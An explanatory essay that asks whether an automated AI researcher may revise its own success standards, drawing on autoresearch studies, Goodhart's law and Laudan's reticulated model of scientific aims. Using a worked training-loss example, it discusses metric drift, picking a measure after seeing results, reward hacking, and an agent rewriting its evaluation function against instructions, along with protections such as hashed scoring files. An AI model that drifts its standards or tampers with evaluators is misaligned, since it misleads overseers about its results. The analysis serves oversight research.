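# Can an automated researcher legitimately revise its own standards of success?

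## What it means to change a standard of success

An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses questions, runs studies and judges the results with little human direction. Its standard of success is the set of aims, measures, weights and thresholds it uses to decide whether a result is good. Usually a person supplies the standard at the start. Partway through, the system may find that the standard is poor and propose another. Human scientists also change their standards, for good reasons and bad. An outsider can struggle to tell which, because either way the paper contains a new measure and a result that looks good on it.

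Systems of this kind already exist. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent a research area in one or two sentences (societal problems that can be studied with open data) and left it to write candidate questions, pick one, run the study and write the paper. Fujimura separates three decisions: the area, the specific question, and which finished outputs to show. In earlier demonstrations, people made the first and last of these decisions. Here the agent chose the question, and nobody filtered the outputs, since Fujimura reported all five runs. Choosing the question also involved deciding how to measure the answer. A different AI model, acting as a critic, commented on the agent's top five questions, and in every run its comments led the agent to change how it would measure its chosen question before the main results were in.

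### Why open-ended work strains a fixed measure

Plenty of work comes with a ready test, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a proof. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes evaluation in such settings as "fast, cheap, and decisive". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch method relies on this kind of evaluation, with an agent repeatedly editing one file to improve one number. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that an agent swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", a condition that much of science does not meet.

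Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks crisp when experts reliably agree on what counts as a correct answer, and fuzzy when there are no clear criteria and reasonable experts may differ. Many tasks in AI safety are fuzzy. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for safety, such as tests of honesty. Judging how much evidence of safety a good honesty score provides is itself a fuzzy task.

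*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research tasks built from published papers. Thirty had a computable objective. In the other seventy, the environment gave the agent no feedback on whether it was making progress.

A bad score on a ready-made test reflects on the candidate, but when no such test exists, the fault may lie with either the candidate or the measure, and the researcher has to work out which. The answer sometimes takes years to emerge, and sometimes the current evaluator (the program, model or person that applies the standard) cannot recognise the value of a new idea at all, a difficulty that Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. To find the fault, a researcher has to check what it has produced against what it has found and ask whether its approach is sound. Fei and colleagues found that, across 800 runs, their agents lacked a loop for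 doing this. That diagnosis is less certain than the number of runs suggests, because human annotators agreed less about failures of judgement than about plain contradictions between a report and its code.

### Five different changes

Suppose an agent is told to improve the training of a small language model until its validation loss falls to 3.20. Validation loss is the average penalty a model receives for failing to predict text held out of its training, so lower is better. The people who wrote the instruction want a model that is useful for reading and answering questions. After forty runs, the agent proposes to score its work instead by downstream accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on reading and reasoning tests.

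That is one of five changes that are easy to confuse.

| Change | What the agent might propose | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Score runs by accuracy instead of loss | The aim of a useful model |
| New weights | Count reading questions double and arithmetic half | The aim and the list of measures |
| New threshold | Accept a loss of 3.30 where the target was 3.20 | The aim and the measure |
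| New evaluator | Let a second model mark the answers by the same rules | The aim, the measure and the threshold |
| New aim | Give up on usefulness and look for the model that is cheapest to run | Possibly nothing |

Changing an evaluator, a proxy or a set of weights calls for different evidence in each case. Researchers can check a new evaluator by having it and the old one mark the same answers, then counting the disagreements. Adopting a new proxy depends on the factual claim that it tracks the aim more closely than the old one did. Choosing new weights depends partly on facts and partly on what people want the model for. Real systems already make some of these changes. For example, SAGA, which Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, writes new scoring functions and reweights old ones while its aim, such as a potent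 and safe antibiotic, stays fixed.

Which row a change belongs in can depend on unwritten reasons for the original goal. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces a real autoresearch instruction whose stated goal is to minimise validation bits per byte, which is validation loss in another unit. Switching to accuracy changes the aim if low loss was itself the aim, but only changes the proxy if someone wanted low loss because it tends to come with a useful model.

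### Three reasons for one revision

Suppose the agent's lowest loss so far is 3.29, from run 22. Run 31 has a loss of 3.35, but it answers more test questions correctly than any other run.

One possible reason for the switch is that loss no longer predicts usefulness, which does happen. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small during training. The value that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best model after further training on reasoning tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers a mechanism. When a conventional language model with a billion parameters trained on the same text 64 times, its validation loss began to climb, but its multiple-choice scores kept improving. Loss depends on the absolute probability that the model gives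 to the right text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends on whether the right option beats the wrong ones. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while its nearest rival's falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the loss gets worse, but the right answer wins by a wider margin. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between accuracy and perplexity (loss in another unit) in models that had gone through post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds.

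In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, runs from every training strategy and model size fell on a single curve, so loss alone was enough to predict the downstream score. The agent therefore can't just cite the literature. It has to show that loss fails to predict usefulness in its own setting, on data held out from the search that made it suspicious. If it measures usefulness with the accuracy tests it wants to adopt, it will show only that two proxies disagree. To settle which is better, it needs a more direct measure of usefulness, perhaps from people using a handful of the models for the intended work.

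A less respectable reason is that the agent has built its write-up around run 31, and run 31 scores badly on loss. Choosing the measure after seeing the results can change which run counts as best. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports eight training configurations of a small model. The one with the lowest loss came second on accuracy, at 42.9%, and the most accurate, at 43.3%, came third on loss. Scores on individual tasks vary a lot at that size, so a gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence of a real difference, and the researchers kept loss as their primary measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a similar practice in workplaces, where managers apply promotion metrics selectively to disguise decisions they made on other grounds.

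Run 31 may be the better recipe even if the agent's motive for changing the measure is suspect. To find out, the agent could fix the new measure first, train both recipes again from fresh random starting points, and score them on tests it has never looked at. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the researchers picked their recipes on validation loss and ran no downstream benchmarks until they had finished picking. Their best group of combined models then beat their best unregularised model by over 9% on average on those benchmarks. Nobody had chosen the recipes for their benchmark scores, so the scores could serve as a test. The invented agent's existing accuracy figures can't serve as one, because it has watched accuracy for forty runs.

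Or the target may have proved unreachable. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and 3.20 may lie below what this model and budget allow. That would be a reason to set a new threshold but not to switch to accuracy, because a target can be out of reach even on a measure that follows the aim well. Forty failures are also weak evidence of impossibility when the searcher gives up easily. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found that their research agents tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write the report after one shallow pass.

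The proposal could be worded identically in all three cases. Someone who reads only the final paper, which reports accuracy in its results table, cannot tell which case occurred.

### Goodhart's law

The first of those reasons applies more generally. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

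Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identify four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only noise. If the proxy is the goal plus an error, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects large errors. For example, if goal and error are independent bell curves centred on zero, and the goal has four times the variance of the error, then a candidate that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 8. Only a perfect measure avoids this. In the extremal case, the search reaches a range where the old relation between proxy and goal fails, as may have happened with the model that read its text 64 times. The causal case would arise if the agent lowered its loss without making the model more useful, for example by training on text that resembles the validation set. In the adversarial case, a second party with its own goals exploits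 the measure.

Pushing a proxy ever higher does not always harm the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe a case they call benign, in which the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then keeps rising without limit as the proxy is pushed up, even though the proxy is almost useless for telling which of the very top scorers is best. They also construct a case in which very large errors are fairly common and occur mostly where the goal is low, and there pushing the proxy drives the expected goal to its minimum. In practice a researcher sees neither the goal nor the error directly, so it is hard to know which case applies. Good early results do not settle the question, because proxy rewards in AI training follow quality at first and diverge from it under strong optimisation, as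 Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

Keeping a bad proxy is risky. Srinivasan and Paragiri give a clear example, in which an agent was improving a vegetation model's wildfire predictions. Its top candidate scored 0.6774 overall and the runner-up 0.6767, a gap within the noise. But in boreal forest, a region that does burn, accuracy dropped by 0.086 for the top candidate and only 0.004 for the runner-up, a difference that was not visible in the global average. A researcher who kept to the original score would have chosen the worse model. This is a single run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri present it as one.

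Changing the proxy is also risky, and the risk is easier to miss. A new proxy often looks better than the old one partly because nobody has optimized for it yet, and it will also be subject to regressional error. Choosing among proxies after the results are in is itself a form of selection, since it favours proxies that support the preferred result. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the same work, warns that people who design a measure completely after the fact are often justifying decisions they have already made. He would limit late changes to parts of the measure, such as the weights, and have someone not directly involved make the decision.

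### Drift and anchors

Drift is a change, or a series of small changes, in a standard that moves research away from its aim and has no justification independent of the results it favours. The invented agent might relax its loss target to 3.25, then add accuracy on five tests, then drop one of the five because its questions are badly worded. Each step has a plausible excuse, but the dropped test is also the one on which run 31 does worst. Drift doesn't require bad intent. A well-reasoned change that turns out to be mistaken is an ordinary error, not drift.

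To notice drift, someone needs an anchor, which is something the researcher cannot alter and others can use to check a proposed change of standard. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), on how much power mobile-phone transmitters should use, gives a working example. The agent may edit the training file but not the file that scores the results. At every iteration, the system verifies the scoring file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Before each run, the agent must also write down what observation would disprove its hypothesis. At the end, the researchers re-scored the winner once on separate data.

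The hash proves only that nobody has changed the file. If the file measures the wrong thing, the hash will still match. It guards well against an agent that would tamper with its score, but it can't show whether a different score would be better. Judging that requires evidence from outside the measure being revised, such as a laboratory test or the experience of the people who need the result.

### Good reasons and the right to decide

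Suppose the invented agent runs the fresh comparison and the switch to accuracy holds up. The agent now has good reasons for the change, which make it epistemically legitimate. Whether the agent may make the change is a separate question of authority. The autoresearch instruction lets the agent modify the training file but forbids it to modify the evaluation function. An agent that rewrote the function anyway, on excellent evidence, would be right about the measure but would violate its instructions. A change can also be authorized without good reasons, as when a supervisor approves the switch because run 31 makes a nicer announcement.

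Authority over measures of success is already shifting. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and a later one in which agents invent new metrics and people review the output, much as a funding body reviews its grants. In Fujimura's system, the research agent decided which of the critic's points to adopt. By contrast, Srinivasan and Paragiri take the final decision away from the agent, arguing that whoever is optimising a score is badly placed to notice that it is wrong. However, their outside judge ran on the same underlying model as the agent, so it may have shared some of the agent's blind spots.

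How much must be decided by authority rather than evidence depends on the change. If the change replaces one evaluator with another, both can mark the same hundred answers, which leaves little to argue about. Whether evidence can bear on a change of aim depends on the model of scientific reasoning. On the hierarchical model, aims justify methods and nothing stands above the aims, so evidence can never give the agent a reason to change them. On the philosopher Larry Laudan's reticulated model, what a researcher learns about the world can also count against an aim.

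## The hierarchical and reticulated models of scientific rationality

On the hierarchical model, scientists settle a disagreement by moving up a level until they find something they agree on. Lugg (1986), in *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, sets out the levels as Laudan described them in *Science and Values* (1984). Disputes about facts are at the bottom. Two chemists who disagree about whether a compound kills a bacterium can turn to rules of method they both accept, such as requiring repeated trials against an untreated sample. If they disagree about the rules, they can ask which rules better serve the aims they share. If they disagree about the aims, they have no higher level to turn to. Defenders of the model either assume that all scientists have the same aims, so that such disputes never arise, or accept that nobody can resolve them.

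The model rests on a means-end view of rationality. Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Rationality*, gives the example of a man who jumps fully clothed from a bridge into a river. The jump may be rational if he wants to save a drowning swimmer and thinks he can. It is irrational if he wants to reach the other bank as fast as possible. Rules of method are also judged by the aim they serve. A double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting the drug, is a good rule for people who want to avoid certain errors. Hempel also imagines people who want their beliefs about the world to give them emotional security. They would do well to ignore experiments and reject any upsetting consequence of what they already believe. On the means-end view, their rules can't be faulted, because rules only have to suit the aim.

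Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories and avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are added only to save a theory from bad results. Laudan thought this advice left out a condition, so he restated it as advice for people who want very risky theories, as Freedman (2006) reports in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*. Popper had no further argument for why anyone should want such theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he and the mathematician Henri Poincaré treated the goals of science as conventions. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, reports that Hans Reichenbach, a leading logical empiricist, attributed the choice of aims to "volitional decisions", or acts of will. Cíntora also reports Laudan's charge that Popper asked only for a consistent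 set of aims, but doubts that the charge is fair to Popper.

Laudan grouped Popper and Reichenbach under what he called the Leibnizian ideal, as Michalska (2011) reconstructs it in *Siateczkowy model rozwoju nauki a struktura racjonalnego działania*. According to this ideal, the right rules and enough evidence will settle any factual dispute, so a lasting dispute must be due to missing evidence or someone's irrationality. Laudan thought this was too optimistic even about the lower levels of the hierarchy, because rules of method sometimes don't settle the choice between two theories, and different sets of rules can serve the same aims.

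The top level, where scientists set their aims, causes more trouble. Cíntora imagines a creationist whose central aim is to find theories consistent with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that aim, checking theories against scripture is a proper method, and it rules out modern geology and the theory of evolution. If aims are a free choice, a geologist can only reply that she has chosen a different one.

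The hierarchical model does leave some room to argue about aims, because people often call something an aim when they want it for the sake of something else. Paul Feyerabend wanted a more subjective science, guided partly by taste, and thought a world without science as we know it would be more pleasant. Hempel answered that anyone serious about human happiness would still need reliable knowledge of how to bring it about. His argument treats reliable knowledge as a means to happiness, so it has force only against someone who, like Feyerabend, wants happiness.

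### Kuhn and the change of everything at once

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the problem harder. Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers work within a shared framework, or paradigm, broken by revolutions in which one paradigm replaces another. He argued that theory affects what scientists count as an observation and that both are tied to the field's standards and goals, so a revolution can change all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some older practitioners can hardly recognise the result as their own field, and that the two sides have no fixed measure of success for comparing the paradigms.

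Suppose a field has theory T, methods M and aims A before a revolution, and T\*, M\* and A\* afterwards. The new theory may look like a failure by the old methods and aims, because it leaves out questions that researchers used to care about. It looks like a success by the new methods and aims, but those came in along with the theory, so using them to justify the change would be circular. Kuhn's account supplies no other methods and aims that a neutral judge could use.

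A milder version of the difficulty arises even when the values stay the same. Kuhn thought that scientists share a preference for theories that are accurate, broad in scope, fruitful and simple, but that these preferences don't always determine which theory to choose. Cíntora illustrates this with two sixteenth-century astronomers who share the same values. One gives more weight to simplicity and sides with Copernicus, while the other cares more about agreement with the rest of physics, which was then Aristotle's, and keeps the Earth-centred model.

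Kuhn compared a scientist's change of paradigm to a religious conversion, and Imre Lakatos accused him of replacing rationality with mob rule. Kuhn denied that science was irrational and called scientific behaviour, taken as a whole, "the best example we have of rationality". He suggested that scientists look ahead as well as back. They may see that the old paradigm has run out of ways to solve its problems and that the new one offers plenty of interesting work. That gives them a reason to switch paradigms, but a field can be full of interesting work and still be heading in the wrong direction.

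Laudan thought that Kuhn had kept more of the hierarchical model than he realised. On Michalska's reconstruction, each of Kuhn's paradigms is a small hierarchy with nothing above its aims. Agreement about theory must then accompany agreement about aims, an assumption Laudan called the covariance fallacy. Without this assumption, people who disagree about aims may still share many facts and methods, which they can use to argue about those aims.

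### Laudan's alternative

Laudan kept the three levels but stopped ranking them. He called his model reticulated, which means net-like. Aims still justify methods, and methods still justify theories, but theories also limit methods. Once medical researchers know that patients can improve because they expect to, they have a reason to blind their trials. Methods also limit aims, since researchers cannot pursue an aim that no method can advance. Michalska's example is the study of living cells. Biologists can aim to explain what the parts of a cell do only because chemical markers and instruments let them observe those parts. Theories also bear on aims directly, because the theories a field accepts are evidence of what it values.

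If everything can change, there has to be a way to judge the changes. Freedman describes scientists holding one or two parts of the network fixed for the time being while they reconsider another. Later, they may reconsider one of the parts they had held fixed.

This gives Laudan a way around Kuhn's puzzle. Suppose the field adopts T\* because it does better than T by the old methods M. T\* then exposes a flaw in M, so the field moves to M\*, which serves the old aims A better. Finally, T\* and M\* together show that A cannot be achieved, and the field adopts A\*. By the end the theory, methods and aims have all changed, but at each step the scientists had a reason that relied on parts they were not changing. A historian who looked only at the start and the end would see a revolution. Laudan claims that, in the actual history of science, Kuhn was wrong to think that theories, methods and aims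 sometimes all change at once.

The last step in the sequence is weaker than the others. Showing that A is out of reach gives the field a reason to drop A, but it doesn't show that A\* is the right replacement.

Lugg doubts that Laudan had a new model. When Laudan writes that methods justify theories, he treats the methods as already established. When he writes that facts and methods bear on aims, he shows that they rule some aims out, which Lugg points out is not the same as justifying an aim. Defenders of the hierarchical model already accept that data can rule out a theory, so they could accept that facts can rule out an aim and keep the rest of their model. On this reading, Laudan improved the hierarchical model without replacing it. Lugg may well be right that the model is still hierarchical. But Popper treated aims as conventions and Reichenbach treated them as acts of will, and neither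 view allowed for evidence against an aim, so defenders who now accept such evidence are making a substantial concession.

### Can anyone reach the aim?

Laudan's main test is realizability. Anyone who adopts an aim should have grounds for believing it can be achieved, and should drop it if there are none. Iranzo (1995), in *Epistemic Values in Science*, works through the three ways Laudan thought an aim could fail, all of which Laudan called utopian.

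An aim is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. Laudan's example is the aim of infallible knowledge. A physical law covers every case there will ever be, but scientists can check only the cases they have access to, so the most they can say is that it has not failed yet.

An aim is semantically utopian if its supporters can't say clearly what it is. Laudan counted simplicity and elegance as utopian in this sense, because most people who praise them can neither define them nor agree on good examples. Iranzo agrees about elegance but thinks simplicity has too many meanings rather than none. A simple theory might have few kinds of entity, few parameters or few basic principles, or it might make calculations easy. Iranzo would treat these as separate aims and test each one.

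Finally, an aim is epistemically utopian if people can define it but can't tell when they have reached it. Laudan's example is truth. A philosopher can explain what it would mean for a theory to correspond to the world and still have no way to find out whether any particular theory does. Laudan concluded that truth was not a reasonable aim for science, which put him at odds with scientific realists, who think the aim of science is to find true theories.

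Past failure to achieve an aim doesn't by itself mean that the aim fails the test. Iranzo notes that an aim may be achievable even if no theory has achieved it so far. Lugg asks whether the lack of any known method shows that an aim is unrealizable, since a method may exist that nobody has found.

### Does the work match the stated aim?

Laudan's other test is whether the aims scientists profess agree with the aims implicit in the work they accept. In the eighteenth century, the official view was that science should not postulate things nobody could observe, yet researchers kept producing theories that did so. Philosophers eventually changed the official view to allow the method of hypothesis.

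Iranzo also recounts Laudan's example of intelligibility. Followers of Descartes objected to Newton's physics because they found it unintelligible that bodies could act on each other at a distance. They wanted explanations in which bodies push each other by contact. But by the 1740s they could not convincingly show that action by contact was any easier to understand. No available theory had eliminated every suspect notion, despite serious efforts, and Laudan thought it had become more reasonable to give up intelligibility as an aim.

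A failure of coherence is less decisive than a failure of realizability. It shows that something is wrong, but scientists could respond by changing their theories or methods and keeping the aim. Iranzo calls the coherence test too "soft" and suspects that even Laudan's opponents could accept it. Freedman notes that it almost disappears from Laudan's later writings, which rely on realizability.

According to Cíntora, Laudan added a related requirement that any new aim must let scientists go on counting much of their best past work as scientific. Without a requirement like this, his other tests would allow aims like gathering data at random. Cíntora asks how much past work is enough, and how anyone knows which work is the best. Laudan answered that people can recognise practical success before they have any philosophy of science. Medicine succeeds, for example, when it can predict and alter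 the course of common diseases. Cíntora thinks this only shifts the problem to choosing the examples of success, because a creationist could start from different ones. He compares Laudan's approach to telling people to be just by imitating St Francis, and then explaining that we know St Francis was just because he fits our idea of justice.

The coherence test is also easy to abuse. A researcher who likes a result can usually find some aim it serves, then offer the match as a reason to adopt that aim. The test has force only when people had already accepted the work for other reasons before anyone proposed the new aim.

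### Objections to the tests

Cíntora mainly objects that Laudan confuses attaining a goal with promoting it. In one place Laudan calls a goal utopian if no action would promote it, and in another if nobody could achieve it. Perfect social justice is utopian only by the second definition, since people can bring a society closer to justice even if they will never make it perfectly just. Cíntora calls such goals ideals, and compares giving them up to a tantrum in which someone who can't have all of something refuses any of it. He adds that people often have no sensible way to lower the target. Someone who seeks self-knowledge, for example, can't say in advance how much would be enough.

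Other philosophers give him some support. Freedman points out that nobody calls people irrational for working towards world peace, or for trying never to fight with their mothers. Hempel argues that complete knowledge of the world is impossible even in principle, because no language can express every fact. But he still thinks science can aim at a series of ever more accurate and comprehensive beliefs.

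Some of Cíntora's other arguments are weaker. He points out that people admire idealists such as Socrates, but people can admire someone without thinking that everything he did was rational. Cíntora concedes that his arguments are not individually conclusive. In an earlier version of the paper, he also accuses Laudan of failing to separate very difficult goals from impossible ones, citing Soviet dissidents in the 1950s, who had little chance of winning political freedom. That seems unfair, because Laudan tests whether an aim is possible, and the dissidents' aim was possible, though unlikely to be achieved.

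Laudan also has a partial reply to the main complaint. In a passage that Iranzo quotes, Laudan rejects a goal if there is no way of detecting when someone has reached it "or is coming closer to realization". On that wording, an ideal is acceptable as long as people can tell whether they are making progress. This weaker test is more plausible, but it rules out much less. Realists can say that science makes progress towards truth by eliminating errors, and Laudan then has to show that nobody can detect that progress either.

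Cíntora also defends vague goals. People who can't define a goal often pursue it by getting rid of what it clearly isn't, as when they try to become wise by avoiding foolishness. This approach is fallible, as all approaches are.

His objection about weights is harder to answer. Aims conflict, as they did for the two astronomers, and Laudan doesn't explain how to rank them. Any rule for ranking them would express a further value, which someone else might not share. Cíntora concludes that reason cannot settle the matter, which may be too strong. Iranzo points out that scientists value simplicity less for its own sake than for what tends to come with it, such as accurate prediction. In that case simplicity is a proxy, and its past record is evidence of how much it should count. This helps with values that are means to something else, but not when two people have different ultimate aims.

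Laudan denied that any level has priority, yet he judged every aim by two tests, realizability and coherence. Lugg suggests that a defender of the hierarchical model could call these tests "metagoals" and put them at the top of the hierarchy. Harvey Siegel, another critic, grants that evidence can show that an aim is utopian, but denies that it can show that people ought not to pursue utopian aims. The philosopher David Resnik thinks that Laudan repeated some of the errors he had found in the hierarchical model, and would repair Laudan's model by giving the tests no privileged status. Resnik regards them as just rules of scientific method. If so, they should be open to revision like any other method.

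Freedman reaches a similar position by answering Siegel. She argues that which norms scientists follow is an empirical question, and that the record shows they sometimes criticise an aim as unrealizable. The norm against unrealizable aims then has the same kind of support as other claims about science, but it holds only for communities that follow it. Another community might care more about whether an aim has practical uses. Laudan could hardly insist that the norm was universal, because he accepted that scientists have dropped some aims for other reasons. He and the philosopher John Worrall later disputed whether such a model still needs something that nobody may revise.

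The philosopher Patrick Suppes agreed with much of Laudan's *Science and Values* but thought its treatment of values was undeveloped. Laudan mentions truth, coherence, simplicity and predictive fertility as examples of scientific values without giving a systematic account of them. He calls for extensive empirical research on methods and aims, but mostly offers short lists of historical episodes, and his own case against realism is a traditional philosophical argument. Suppes wanted either quantitative studies or detailed histories of how values had worked in particular research. He was also surprised that Laudan discussed rules of inference without mentioning modern probability and statistics. This omission matters for the realizability test because Laudan asks for grounds to believe that an aim is achievable but doesn't say how strong they should be, and in practice a researcher would need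 statistics to assess their strength.

### What each model permits in the training run

The invented agent was told to reach a validation loss of 3.20. Its best result is 3.29, from run 22. It now proposes to score its work by accuracy instead, and run 31 has the highest accuracy.

If the people in charge chose loss only as a proxy for usefulness, under both models the agent can replace it on evidence that accuracy is the better proxy. If low loss was the aim itself, the agent cannot justify the change this way under the hierarchical model. It can report that 3.20 looks out of reach and that a different run would do better on a different measure, but neither fact is a reason to value accuracy. The people who set the aim could still choose a new one, but no evidence could show that the old one was a mistake.

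On the reticulated model, the agent can at least test that aim. Suppose it trains the same small model on more and more text, using several recipes, and the loss always levels off at around 3.25. That would be better evidence against the target of 3.20 than forty failed runs, and the agent should probably drop it. But if Cíntora is right about ideals, the agent can keep low loss as an aim, since it can still get closer to the limit. Run 22 then stays in first place because it is closer to the limit than run 31.

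An argument from coherence might take the agent further. Suppose that in three earlier projects the team said it wanted the lowest loss, but each time kept a model that had a higher loss and answered questions better. The agent could use these records to show the team that its choices don't match its stated aim. The team might then adopt accuracy as its aim, or decide it had chosen badly three times. The agent could not cite run 31 as a fourth example, because they are still trying to decide whether run 31 counts as a success.

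Laudan's tests could also do harm here. "A useful model" is a vague aim, and nobody can know for certain that they have built one. Accuracy is easy to define and check. An agent that applied the tests strictly might throw out usefulness and keep accuracy, which would turn a proxy into the aim because it is easier to measure. Iranzo's treatment of simplicity suggests a better way. The agent could divide usefulness into parts, such as finding a fact in a long document or recognising when a document doesn't contain the answer, and look for evidence about each. It could also follow Cíntora and start with the failures, since people who can't define a useful model can often tell when one is useless to them.

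Neither model helps much to set weights that depend on what people want. If the people who will use the AI model care more about reading than arithmetic, the agent has to learn that from them.

On the hierarchical model, switching to the aim of finding the cheapest model to run would be a decision without rational grounds. On Laudan's reticulated model, the agent could argue for dropping usefulness only if usefulness failed one of the tests, and nothing in the forty runs shows that it does. Low running cost would pass the realizability test because it is achievable, clear and simple to measure, but so would many other aims that nobody wants. The tests can therefore give a reason to abandon an aim without determining which aim should replace it.

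Laudan's model also limits how much the agent can revise at once. Suppose that in a single step the agent replaces loss with accuracy, drops one of its five accuracy tests and changes its estimate of the lowest possible loss. It could then use each change to justify the others, with nothing fixed to check them against. While it argues against loss, the agent should leave the five tests and the record of past runs unchanged. If one of the tests is badly worded, the agent can argue that separately, on grounds that don't depend on which run scores best.

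## Whether something must stay fixed

An agent that keeps its accuracy tests fixed while it argues against using loss as a measure can base its argument on those tests. Later it may want to revise the tests too, arguing from whatever measure replaced loss. Laudan's model allows this, because every aim and method is open to revision in its turn. John Worrall thought this openness was fatal to the model. His 1988 review of *Science and Values* led to a short, sharp exchange with Laudan, which Sankey later tried to settle in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (1996). Both Worrall and Laudan wanted to avoid relativism, here the view that a standard is right only for the people who hold it, so nobody can call one standard better than another.

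### The exchange between Worrall and Laudan

1. Worrall began from the thought that nobody can call a change progress without a standard to judge it by. If every standard can change, the only one available is the one we happen to hold now.
2. People with other standards could look at the same episode and call it a decline. Unless some standard is independent of both sides, neither side is mistaken. Worrall concluded that science needs an unchanging core of principles for appraising theories, and that without one Laudan's model "collapses into relativism".
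3. Laudan replied in 1989 that permanence doesn't help. Even if scientists had reasoned by the same principles since science began, a relativist could still ask what justifies those principles. That scientists have always used them is no answer.
4. To answer the relativist, Laudan went on, someone has to show that certain methods are better than others. Anyone who can do that has justified today's methods, even if they differ from the methods of three centuries ago.
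5. Worrall answered in the same year that nobody can meet this demand in full. Every justification rests on something that a critic can question in turn. Eventually people have to stop arguing and "'dogmatically' assert certain basic principles of rationality". If that is relativism, he wrote, "relativism wins".
6. He still thought that the serious danger came from changeable standards. Someone with eccentric principles can say that science may adopt them in the near future, and ask why he should give them up now.

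Laudan is clearly right about permanence, since a rule that has never changed may just be an old mistake. Worrall is also right that justification has to end somewhere. He cites Lewis Carroll's parable in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that it follows from them. The tortoise then asks for another premise, and so on without end.

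But the regress supports Worrall less than it seems to. It shows that every argument rests on some assumption its author doesn't argue for, but that assumption can differ from one dispute to another. Worrall claimed in 1988 that all arguments, in every century, rest on the same one, and the regress doesn't show that.

Laudan's position was also milder than the one Worrall attacked. He held that scientists had abandoned or changed some central rules of method, and he saw no reason to exempt any particular rule from revision. Neither claim implies that all the rules change together. But Laudan still has to be able to tell the man with eccentric principles that those principles are worse now, whatever science does later.

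### Testing a rule of method

Laudan did so through normative naturalism, which he developed in a series of papers from 1987. The position is naturalist because it treats rules of method as claims about the world, which evidence can support or undermine, and normative because those claims yield advice.

Laudan restates Popper's advice as "if you want risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". In this form, the advice depends on the factual claim that people who avoid such hypotheses get risky theories more often than people who don't. Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, give the general form of this claim, which is that following a rule achieves a goal more often than following any alternative.

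If the aim changes, the judgment of the rule can change too. Laudan reported that the historical record counts against the ban on ad hoc hypotheses when the aim is theories that predict reliably. Nola and Sankey mention an episode that suggests how a ban could backfire. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could see them do so, and Copernicus saved his theory by placing the stars very far away. He was right, but the observations that confirmed this took three hundred years, and a strict ban would have made astronomers reject his hypothesis.

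The version about prediction better illustrates Laudan's idea. An ad hoc hypothesis makes a theory less risky almost by definition, so the version about risky theories hardly needs evidence. But we can find out whether such hypotheses make predictions less reliable only by checking the historical record.

In principle, Laudan's followers would count how often each rule had worked. But Nola and Sankey point out that his followers checked proposed rules against historical cases without gathering large numbers of them or doing a statistical analysis. A proper count would need a theory of sampling to determine how many cases are enough, and part of that theory is mathematics that no historical evidence supports or refutes. So normative naturalism can't be entirely empirical.

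An automated researcher is better placed than a historian to test rules like these. It could follow "keep the recipe with the lowest loss" in fifty projects and a rival rule in fifty more, then compare the results. It would still need a way to tell which projects produced useful models.

### Sankey on the regress

Sankey thinks normative naturalism answers Worrall's original complaint. Justifying a method means comparing it with the alternatives. If today's methods serve an aim more reliably than earlier ones did, a historian can call the change progress, even if no single rule lasted throughout. This judgment is relative to the aim. Sankey replies that people can assess aims rationally too, so this part of his answer depends on how good Laudan's tests for aims are.

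He takes the regress more seriously. Suppose a doctor has evidence that blind trials expose more useless drugs than open trials do. A sceptic asks why she accepts the evidence. She cites evidence that the hospital records are accurate, and the sceptic asks why she accepts that. She can go on for ever, return to the evidence she started with, or stop. None of these supports the original evidence, so the sceptic concludes that blind trials are no better founded than open trials or consulting an astrologer.

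Laudan had anticipated this and proposed stopping at the principle that if one way of acting has consistently promoted an aim and a rival has not, we should assume the first will keep doing better. Rules that pass this test can then help test others.

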